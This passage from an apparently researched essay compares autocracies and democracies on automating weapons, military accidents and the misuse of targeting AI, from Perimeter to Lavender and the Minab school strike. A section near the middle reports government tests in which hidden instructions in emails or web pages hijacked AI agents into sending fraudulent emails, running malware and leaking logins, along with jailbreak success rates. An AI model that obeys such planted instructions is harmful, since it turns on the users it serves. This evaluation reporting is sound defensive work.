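The United States faced a similar problem and chose differently. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, with a general on board who could take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. This is some evidence that democracies trust their officers more, but it's limited, because Perimeter also left the last decision to officers, and they were junior.

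Poseidon, a more recent Russian case, is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Putin unveiled it in 2018 and announced a successful test in October 2025. Its target, such as a port, would presumably be fixed before launch, so the machine would decide only how to get there and how to evade defences. But the weapon would travel alone for days, during which its operators could lose control of it or an enemy could hack it.

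Putin presented Poseidon as an answer to American missile defences. If he meant it, he was worried about Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, as the vulnerability explanation predicts. But both cases involve governments in Moscow that were autocratic and felt vulnerable, so they don't distinguish the effect of autocracy from that of vulnerability.

For decades, China was an autocracy with a small nuclear arsenal that a first strike might have destroyed. Either condition might have led it to automate retaliation, yet no Chinese equivalent of Perimeter is publicly known. China generally stored its warheads away from its missiles, which made retaliation slower but gave the leadership tighter control. A ruler who distrusts his officers can therefore restrict their access to warheads instead of automating the launch.

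### China's doubts and its new weapons

Chinese military writers have doubts about AI in conventional war as well. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). These writers expected AI to be central to future wars but worried that China lacked suitable military data and secure networks, and that its AI systems were not trustworthy enough. They also discussed the dangers of unintended escalation and of commanders losing control of their machines.

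Losing command would be a political problem in China as well as a military one, because the party insists on absolute control of the army. The earlier argument about obedient machines assumes that a ruler can rely on software to do what he wants. If he can't, he may see an unpredictable weapon as no safer than a disloyal officer.

These articles are imperfect evidence of what China will do. Experts who complain about poor data may be asking for a bigger research budget, and the generals who buy weapons may be less cautious than the experts. The experts' doubts have evidently not stopped the Chinese military from buying AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou, analysed more than 2,800 of the military's AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024.

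Much less is known about what China has fielded. In September 2025 it paraded uncrewed combat aircraft, ground robots and large underwater drones through Beijing. That year the state-owned company Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI and can carry out support missions by itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour, according to Reuters. In January 2026 state television showed a single soldier supervising a swarm of about 200 drones.

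A parade shows that a weapon exists and that the government wants foreigners to know about it. None of these displays establishes that Chinese forces have a weapon in service that selects human targets without approval. China is not at war, so opponents have no wreckage to examine. China could be further ahead than outsiders know, or its swarms might fail as soon as someone jammed them.

### Regime, war or vulnerability?

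The main cases can be set against the three explanations. "Vulnerability" here means that leaders feared a particular loss that automation might prevent.

| Case | Government | At war? | Vulnerability | Delegated to machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, 1980 | Democracy | No | Missiles too fast for crews | Yes |
| Perimeter, 1985 | Autocracy | In Afghanistan | Loss of leaders and second strike | Mostly |
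| Harpy, around 1990 | Democracy | Intermittently | Enemy air defences | Yes |
| Ukrainian drones, from 2024 | Democracy | Yes | Jamming, shortage of soldiers | In tests, reportedly |
| Russian Molniya, 2026 | Autocracy | Yes | Jamming, loss of pilots | Reportedly |
| China's nuclear forces, for decades | Autocracy | Occasionally | Possible loss of second strike | Not as far as is known |

Regime type is a poor general explanation for why states delegate decisions to machines. Three of the five cases of delegation come from democracies, and the autocracy with perhaps the most vulnerable major arsenal apparently held back. Regime type may still matter in nuclear command, where Moscow went further than Washington, and it helps predict which states acquired armed drones after 2011.

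War explains the recent timing much better than the type of government does. Russia and Ukraine have very different governments, and both moved towards drones that choose targets once jamming and losses made human pilots a weakness. But war can't be the whole explanation, because the United States was at peace when it introduced Phalanx, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan gave Moscow no reason to build Perimeter.

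Perceived vulnerability fits the most cases, with war as its most urgent form. But it fits too easily, because almost every army fears something, and the relevant fear is easy to identify after the weapon exists. The six cases were also picked for being well known, so they aren't a proper sample. China's nuclear forces show that even a serious vulnerability doesn't always lead to automation.

A better test would be to name the vulnerable states in advance. If this explanation is right, Taiwan, South Korea and the Baltic democracies should hand targeting decisions to machines earlier than autocracies that face little foreign threat. If those autocracies do so first, and use the machines to replace soldiers they distrust, Horowitz's theory will look much stronger.

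## Do autocracies have more military accidents?

Published records don't establish that autocracies have more military accidents than democracies. They do show that autocracies have usually been slower to admit the accidents outsiders could see. Nobody knows how many others they have hidden, which makes the question harder to answer. The most detailed work on how military software causes accidents covers only the United States.

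### How purchasing causes accidents

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces three American accidents back to decisions that officials and contractors made years earlier. The Pentagon has usually bought software through the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements and a contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system, in that order. The people who will operate it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive.

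Ding argues that this makes accidents more likely in three ways. Contractors design confusing screens and controls, they don't learn how crews will really use the system, and hazards found in late tests stay because fixing them may mean reworking the whole design. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of the decisions relevant to safety came at the concept stage, before there was anything to test.

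In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system, one of the most advanced of its time, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so sailors had to work it out from successive readings, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships off Vietnam, had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s, without success. The Navy's 153-page investigation refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

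In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its crew had lost track of which station controlled the steering and the propellers. The ship had touch screens in place of mechanical throttles, and the Navy hadn't consulted its own experts on how people use machines. Crews the Navy surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred the mechanical controls.

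Ding's fourth case went well. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US Air Force scheduled flights with a program from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, which had worked with users throughout development. The number of flights overloaded the program, and Kessel Run fixed it within 12 hours with the users' help.

That is one success over 17 days, and a failure would have disrupted flights more than it endangered lives, so the contrast is weak evidence that early feedback prevents accidents. Other explanations also fit the accidents. Some scholars expect accidents in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to react. Others stress training, and the McCain's crew was poorly trained and exhausted. Ding accepts that each accident had several causes. His strongest evidence is that people had often identified the particular fault beforehand.

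This theory doesn't depend on whether a country holds elections. A democracy bought all of these systems, and its politics helped to preserve the waterfall model, because large contractors used their ties with politicians and officials to protect their contracts. An autocrat could in principle order his arms industry to consult the troops. But early feedback works only if soldiers dare to report problems with a favoured company's product, such as an unreadable screen, and the argument about unreported faults gives reason to doubt that soldiers in an autocracy would.

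Ding wanted to include other countries but lacked the archives and the people to interview. For the United States, he could use declassified papers and the work of congressional auditors. The auditors had finished their interviews before the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, and three weeks after the accident they published a long list of weaknesses in the tests of the Aegis combat system. Their access is a real advantage of democracy, though it did not prevent the passengers' deaths. The same auditors had earlier found that the Army went ahead with production of the Patriot air-defence system although tests had revealed major problems.

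### The Patriots in Iraq and the Soviet false alarm

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. On March 23 a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it, without casualties. About a week later, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

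The Patriot's operators and the pilots who flew near it knew from training that it was poor at telling friend from foe. Tests had also shown that it could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, but nobody had corrected that fault or taught the operators about it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little experience, about a minute to decide and few ways to check the computer's classification. A Pentagon review board said in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that a known weakness had never been properly fixed.

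The F/A-18 case was harder to foresee. When several Patriot radars positioned close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. Consulting crews earlier might not have revealed this, so Ding's explanation fits the Tornado case better.

The Soviet false alarm that Stanislav Petrov caught in 1983 caused no deaths. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, new warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to advise his superiors, and he judged the alarm false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was too new to trust, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

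Petrov could compare the alarm with a second set of sensors, and as an engineer he knew the warning system was immature. His idea of how an American attack would look also gave him reason to doubt the alarm. The Patriot's operators had to judge an ambiguous dot with less time and worse information. These differences explain the two outcomes at least as well as regime type does, and a less sceptical Soviet officer might have reported the alarm as real.

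American warning computers failed in a similar way. In 1979, data from a training tape made them report a major Soviet attack, and the United States took the first steps towards retaliating before it discovered the mistake.

After each failure, the authorities looked first at the operators. By his own account, Petrov was reprimanded for not filling in his logbook, because rewarding him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the satellites. The US Army began by studying whether its Patriot crews were vigilant enough, but its researchers widened the inquiry to 20 years of the system's development and warned against blaming the crews too much. The Army changed the software and the displays but, according to Ding, not how it bought such systems.

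### Five airliners

Shot-down airliners allow a fairer comparison between autocracies and democracies than most military accidents do, because a government can't hide the deaths of passengers whose families and airline are expecting them. These cases also involve the kind of error that military AI could make, which is misjudging whether an aircraft is a threat when data is limited and there are often only minutes to decide.

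| Flight | State responsible | Deaths | Cause | First admission | Inquiry or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, September 1983 | Soviet Union | 269 | Airliner strayed off course; commanders treated it as a spy plane | 5 days | Full international report after almost 10 years |
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | United States | 290 | Crew mistook it for a fighter | Same day | Navy report public in about 7 weeks |
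| Malaysia Airlines 17 (MH17), July 2014 | Russia | 298 | Crew probably mistook it for a Ukrainian military aircraft | None | Dutch convictions after 8 years |
| Ukraine International 752, January 2020 | Iran | 176 | Misaligned radar; operator took it for a missile | 3 days | Iranian report after 14 months |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, December 2024 | Russia | 38 | Air defences fired during a drone attack | Over 9 months | Settlement after almost 16 months |

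The United States quickly admitted that it had shot down the Iranian airliner, but was much slower to admit facts that made it look worse. President Reagan's *Statement on the Destruction of an Iranian Jetliner* (1988), issued the same day, expressed regret and promised a full investigation, but also called the shooting "a proper defensive action" and said that the aircraft had ignored repeated warnings. The Vincennes had sent most of those warnings on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. Eight days later, according to a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the president still thought the shooting justifiable but offered the families compensation *ex gratia*, meaning without accepting legal liability. The former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the ship had been inside Iranian waters.

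Russia, by contrast, took months to admit that its missiles had exploded near the Azerbaijani flight. Officials first suggested poor visibility or a bird strike, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Missiles Exploded Near Azerbaijani Plane That Crashed Last Year, Putin Admits* (2025). Three days after the crash, Vladimir Putin apologised to Azerbaijan and said that air defences had been working at the time, but he did not take responsibility, according to Fortune's *Putin apologizes to Azerbaijan and admits Russian air defense was working* (2024). Meduza's *Putin admits Russian air defenses downed Azerbaijan Airlines flight last year* (2025) reports that in October 2025 he said two missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft, and blamed a Ukrainian drone in the area and "technical failures" in Russia's air defences.

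In April 2026 the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation. Their *Joint Statement* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system". That could mean a software fault, a crew's mistake or a stray missile, and an engineer trying to prevent the next crash would need to know which. Azerbaijan also dropped its demand that Russia punish those responsible, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*.

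Russia has never admitted its part in the destruction of MH17 over eastern Ukraine. In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence of murder (UN News, *UN aviation council finds Russia responsible for downing of Malaysian Airlines flight*, 2025). In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths and for adding to relatives' suffering by denying involvement and obstructing investigations (Government of the Netherlands, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2025). Russia has appealed to the International Court of Justice against a similar ruling by the UN's aviation body, which it says relied on "fabricated evidence" (Meduza, *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing*, 2025).

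Autocracies were responsible for four of the five losses, but that proportion is weak evidence of which governments are more careful. These are famous cases, and a longer list would include the Libyan airliner that Israeli fighters shot down in 1973, killing 108 people. A fair comparison would divide the number of such accidents by the time each country's air defences spent on alert near civilian routes, but nobody has measured that time. Fighting, or the expectation of it, also preceded every loss in the table except the Korean one. Iran fired on the Ukrainian airliner a few hours after attacking American bases in Iraq, while Iranian air defence crews were waiting for a counterattack.

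Iran had recklessly left its airspace open that night, but Ukraine had also kept its upper airspace open in 2014 while separatists were shooting down its military aircraft at lower altitudes. Of these cases, the Korean one least fits the definition of an accident. The Soviet pilot later said he had seen the aircraft's lights and windows and known it was a civilian type, though he thought it might be spying.

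Regime type is more closely linked to how readily governments admit such accidents, though there are exceptions. Moscow took five days to admit shooting down an airliner in 1983, and Tehran took three in 2020. Both did so after foreign governments had made denial difficult. Iran's admission set off days of protest against its rulers, which helps explain why an autocracy might prefer to say nothing. An elected president may lose votes over such a disaster, but it seldom threatens the whole political system.

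Punishment doesn't fit the pattern. The captain of the Vincennes later received the Legion of Merit, and a Soviet general who ordered the attack on the Korean airliner went on to command Russia's air force. An Iranian court did sentence ten members of the armed forces in 2023, but many victims' families rejected the trial as a sham.

### Chernobyl and natural disasters

Drexel and Kelley, who compared Chinese AI with Chernobyl, are right that secrecy contributed to the disaster. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Soviet plant were running a safety test at low power when the reactor exploded. Because of a design flaw, its control rods could briefly speed up the reaction as they entered the core to shut the reactor down. Soviet specialists had observed this effect at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous it was.

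Officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat. The government announced the accident only on April 28, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. At first, Soviet delegates put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992, after more information had emerged, international experts gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

Democracies have also failed to pass on warnings of this kind. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at another American plant 18 months earlier. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned that operators needed better instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. In 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because an error in its clock grew the longer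 the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer.

The larger differences between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were in the buildings and the aftermath. Three Mile Island released little radiation and had a strong containment structure, which Chernobyl lacked. A US presidential commission published its findings on Three Mile Island within seven months. Such openness would do less to make weapons safer, since all armies keep weapon faults secret.

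Natural disasters allow a statistical test with many more countries. Governments control how often they use their weapons but not how often earthquakes or storms strike, so deaths from these disasters give some idea of how well different governments protect people from similar dangers. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) covers deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

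If autocracies concealed some of their dead, the true difference was larger than Kahn found. But democracy's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other conditions that tend to accompany it. Costa (2012), in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, notes that research had also linked lower death tolls to higher incomes, lower inequality and less corruption, and examines whether repression matters as well. Other researchers have argued that neither democracy nor competent administration is enough by itself. For example, voters may demand flood defences, but capable officials still have to build them.

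Democracies would lose much of the safety advantage that voters provide when it comes to weapons, because the people most at risk from a faulty targeting program usually can't vote in the country that uses it. A government does answer to the families of its own soldiers killed by friendly fire, so democratic pressure should reduce those accidents more than it reduces accidental deaths among foreign civilians. The benefits of competent administration carry over better, since inspectors who can't be bribed make missile ranges safer as well as bridges, under any type of government.

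### Why the safer state can look worse

The number of accidents outsiders see is the true number multiplied by the share that becomes public. Suppose, with invented figures, that an autocracy has 10 serious accidents a year and 30% become known, while a democracy has 6 and 80% become known. Outsiders will count an average of 3 a year for the autocracy and 4.8 for the democracy, so the democracy will appear to have 60% more accidents when it actually has 40% fewer.

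In this example, the democracy looks safer only if fewer than half of its accidents become public. If the disclosure rates are known, dividing the visible accidents by them gives the true totals, which are 10 for the autocracy (3 / 0.3) and 6 for the democracy (4.8 / 0.8). Nobody knows these rates for real armies, and when a rate is low, a small change in it greatly changes the estimated total. If the autocracy's rate were 60%, its 3 visible accidents would mean only 5 in all, and it would be the safer state.

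The bias also depends on the kind of accident. The destruction of an airliner almost always becomes public, whichever country is responsible, but a false alarm that an officer dismisses may stay secret. Newspapers reported the American false alarm of 1979 within days, but the public learned of Petrov's only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A count of false alarms published in 1985 would therefore have made the American warning system look worse than the Soviet one and omitted the most dangerous Soviet case.

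Accidents with military AI will often be hard for outsiders to detect, more like the false alarm than the airliner. If a program wrongly marks a farmhouse as a command post, an analyst may catch the error before it does any harm, or the army may bomb the farmhouse and never learn of the mistake. Foreigners could examine the Russian drone from the Zaporizhzhia strike only because it crashed in a city that Ukraine controlled.

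Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing only accidents that are hard to hide, such as lost airliners, sunken submarines and collisions with foreign ships. Scharre's comparison of the Soviet and American submarine fleets is stronger than most partly for this reason, though smaller accidents on board can stay secret. Researchers can also wait for archives to open, as many Soviet ones did. Neither method will soon show how often China's targeting software fails in trials.

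### Chinese and American models

Outsiders can test China's downloadable models directly, without relying on disclosure, though these models are civilian. The most quoted result, which Remler cited, is that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

The figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and appears in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025. It measures agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. For example, an agent asked to summarise the day's messages might find one with instructions to send its user's password to a stranger. In CAISI's simulated tests, hijacked agents sent fraudulent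 emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

The 12-fold difference is an average for one DeepSeek model, R1-0528, which CAISI rated the company's most secure, compared with the leading American models it tested. The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked. It would be 12 whether they succeeded 6% of the time on DeepSeek's model and 0.5% on the American ones, or 60% and 5%, and that difference would matter a great deal to an army. A separate result is easier to interpret because it gives the actual rates. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

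CAISI isn't neutral. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The center has been more careful about its own numbers, warning that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk. Still, the gaps are large, and they could be real even though CAISI has an interest in finding them.

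A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. Z.ai released it in June 2026, and in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other downloadable models tested but not as long as the closed American ones. Its refusals were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

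CAISI tested different models in its two evaluations, so the results don't measure how much Chinese AI has improved. But GLM-5.2 shows that Chinese models are not necessarily vulnerable to hijacking. Its result is also firmer evidence of Chinese safety work than the official frameworks and speeches of the past few years, because it concerns how a model behaves and comes from a rival government. Drexel and Withers, who expect AI catastrophes to start disproportionately in China, could fairly reply that one company's model is weak evidence about other Chinese models.

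Part of the remaining gap may come from how companies distribute their models. In the 2026 tests of security and refusals, CAISI ran the closed American models with the extra filters that ordinary users get, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers. It warns that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. Comparing downloadable Chinese models with downloadable American ones would better test whether nationality matters. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also remove its refusals, a weakness these tests didn't measure.

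Even if an army retrained such a model and added its own controls, resistance to hijacking would still matter, because an enemy could plant instructions in a radio message or document that it expected the other side to capture and feed to an AI agent. Z.ai published no results on hijacking or refusals, so outsiders know how the model performs on both only because they could download and test it, which they can't do with the version an army uses.

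## Do autocracies misuse military AI more?

Because misuse is deliberate, a government's past treatment of civilians is a reasonable guide to how it will use AI. Autocracies repress their own people more than democracies. The difference is much harder to find in war, because democracies have deliberately killed very large numbers of enemy civilians, and the main statistical studies disagree about whether they do so less than autocracies.

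### Civilians in wars between states

The most encouraging result for democracies comes from *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007), which found that democracies that ratified a treaty on the conduct of war were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. Morrow's explanation is that a democracy's ratification signals that it intends to comply.

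Morrow and Jo (2006) describe the data, which cover wars between states in the twentieth century. Each entry is a score for how well one state followed the rules towards one enemy on one of nine issues, such as the treatment of prisoners or civilians. Germany's treatment of British prisoners in the Second World War is therefore a separate entry from its treatment of Soviet prisoners. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, reports that about 4% of captured Western soldiers died in German camps, compared with 57% of captured Soviet soldiers.

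In the same war, the same dictatorship treated Western and Soviet prisoners very differently. Morrow attributes the difference to reciprocity. Germany and the Western powers had both ratified the rules on prisoners and could retaliate against each other's captives, but the Soviet Union had not ratified them. Nazi plans to conquer and depopulate the east explain the difference at least as well.

Compliance was also worse on issues where individual soldiers had more chances to break the rules. A guard can shoot a prisoner without orders, but a gas attack usually needs a commander's order. AI weapons may be more like gas, since headquarters decides what the software is allowed to attack. If so, their use will depend more on a government's intentions than on its soldiers' discipline, and regime type could matter more than it did with rifles.

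In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) examined how many enemy civilians each state intentionally killed in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They used regression to separate the effect of regime type from those of strategy, war aims, the length of the war and the balance of power. They found no evidence that democracies killed fewer civilians than other states. They also found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer, even among democracies. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition (in which each side tries to wear the other down), in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and in wars with expansive aims. These results held without the world wars.

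Downes (2006) came to a less favourable conclusion about democracies. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, he analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that states deliberately attack civilians for two main reasons. Some want to annex land and get rid of the people living on it. Others are stuck in a costly war and become desperate to win it and to save their own soldiers. His main example of desperation is Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War.

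A second study, *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007), counted civilian deaths in wars from 1900 to 2003. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. In wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies did, and perhaps more. Elections may be part of the reason, because a leader who must answer to soldiers' families has a motive to bomb or starve the enemy's cities instead of ordering another assault.

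These researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. A democracy could do well on most of Morrow's nine issues while bombing cities, which would count heavily against it in a study of civilian deaths. In 2006 Downes recorded only whether a state had attacked civilians and left out states he judged unable to do so. Valentino and colleagues counted civilian deaths, included every state and adjusted for military power. They list these differences but say they can't identify exactly which ones explain the disagreement.

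The choice of measure can change whether democracies or autocracies look worse. In an invented example, three democracies kill 0, 0 and 150,000 civilians in their wars, and three autocracies kill 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Both groups average 50,000. Autocracies look worse if a researcher counts the states that killed any civilians (three against one), but democracies look worse if the researcher counts only those that killed more than 100,000 (one against none).

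The studies also leave out much violence by democracies. Most research on civilian harm covers wars between states or civil wars, as *Civilized Barbarism* points out, and so omits colonial wars, many of which Britain and France fought under elected governments. Morrow's finding may no longer help predict anything, because almost every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions.

American conduct in recent decades looks better, but Downes points out in *Targeting Civilians in War* that in Iraq in 1991 and 2003, the United States could quickly defeat a much weaker enemy without deliberately attacking civilians. Democracies have behaved worst in long, costly wars, and a war with China over Taiwan might be one.

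### Guided bombs in Yemen and Syria

Guided bombs are a closer comparison with AI, because both are meant to hit exactly what the user chooses. Bales and Mutschler (2025) argue in *A New Autocratic Way of War?* that autocracies use this accuracy to attack civilians deliberately, because leaders who control the press and face no free elections face little political backlash at home.

Bales and Mutschler's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* takes Yemen as its main case. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched over 25,000 air raids there between 2015 and 2022. By the paper's figures, more than a third hit civilian sites such as farms, markets, hospitals and water plants. Another 39% of the targets could not be identified, so the true share may be higher. Destroying a well or a fishing boat with unguided bombs would have been wasteful, but guided bombs made it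 practical.

The same two air forces also flew against Islamic State in Syria, in a coalition where the United States controlled the intelligence, the targeting rules and the operations. There they kept more closely to military targets. The comparison is useful because it involves the same governments and air forces, but the wars differed. Saudi Arabia was fighting the Houthis on its own border and wanted to break their hold on western Yemen, while Islamic State was a distant enemy.

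American control seems to have mattered more than American support. The Saudi-led coalition in Yemen also used American bombs and, until late 2018, American refuelling aircraft. Foreign criticism had some effect. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, outsiders paid more attention to the war, and attacks on civilians declined for a time. The attacks increased again when UN monitoring weakened.

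Israel's bombing of Gaza looks like a counterexample, since Israel holds free elections. Bales and Mutschler reply that democracies kill many civilians too, and that weakened checks on the Israeli government may have made civilian deaths less of a political constraint. They note that V-Dem, a research institute that rates political systems, has downgraded Israel from a liberal to an electoral democracy. Their explanation is plausible, but the theory would be untestable if every democracy that killed many civilians counted as an eroding one. Researchers would need to measure the erosion before the war and then check whether it predicts conduct.

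### Russian drones and their pilots

The best-documented drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine are strong evidence that an autocracy misused drones, but not that it misused AI, because human pilots flew them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry reported that Russian drones had killed nearly 150 civilians in and around the city of Kherson since the previous July. The pilots had watched through cameras as their victims walked, cycled or drove, and had sometimes attacked the ambulances that came to help. The commission concluded that these killings were crimes against humanity.

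The evidence about autonomous Russian drones is much thinner. Nobody has shown that Russia programmed any drone, including the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, to look for civilians.

Autonomy could still let Russia extend its Kherson drone campaign to streets that jamming now protects. Investigators would find it harder to prove intent there, because their evidence about Kherson included video that the drones transmitted and Russian channels published.

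### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to +972, an Israeli magazine. According to the magazine, the Gospel recommends buildings to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Nobody has published an error rate for the Gospel, but its known effect is to find targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI had produced 100 in a day.

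*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites +972's reporting that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong and that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was male. According to +972, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. If the error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were not the militants the army was looking for, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

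A check on sex would catch the error if Lavender had marked a woman's phone, but not if it had marked a male police officer or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. The 10% error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. A looser definition would count some of the errors as correct identifications without making anyone in Gaza safer. Lavender treated frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, though people in a war zone often change both.

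The army denies much of this. It told journalists that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the criteria in international law and in its own directives. The army could have this rule and the officers' account of what they did could still be true. In that case, the army had a safeguard that its analysts didn't apply.

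Commanders, not software, decided how many civilian deaths to accept. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) cites +972's report that the army considered about a hundred acceptable to kill one senior Hamas official. The law of war sets no numerical limit, but it prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Software multiplies the effect of such a decision. For example, if commanders accept ten civilian deaths per target, a program that raises the number of targets from one a day to twenty raises the accepted deaths from ten a day to two hundred, without anyone relaxing a rule. Every bomb could still land where the crew aimed it. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that how people define precision partly explains why civilian harm remains so high if these systems are more precise.

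### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. Most of the dead were children. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as lawful targets.

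*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to identify the campaign's most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven's role in the attack on the school is less certain, and the published accounts have changed.

In March, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault for a deadly strike on a school in Iran. Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that early speculation about AI was wrong.

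Later reports complicated this. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them to save time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that an unpublished Pentagon review blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*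 (2026).

These accounts could all be true: people left an outdated entry in a database, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and officers who trusted the system or were in a hurry did not check it. But the claim that AI contributed rests on officials' descriptions of a report that the Pentagon had not released, and those descriptions do not establish that analysts working without Maven would have spotted the school.

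Better image recognition might not have helped. A program that recognised every object perfectly would still fail to identify a school if its pictures were taken before the building became one. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are old and measure a different task.

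If the preliminary findings are right, Minab was an accident, because the officers meant to hit a naval base. The UN mission nevertheless saw grounds to believe it was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians recklessly can be a war crime, though attacking them negligently is not. Whether Minab was a war crime may therefore depend largely on who saw the warnings and why they went ahead.

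American institutions exposed much of this, though not through official publication. Reporters found officials willing to talk, and members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The military's Central Command had received the findings in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) says that in October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections.

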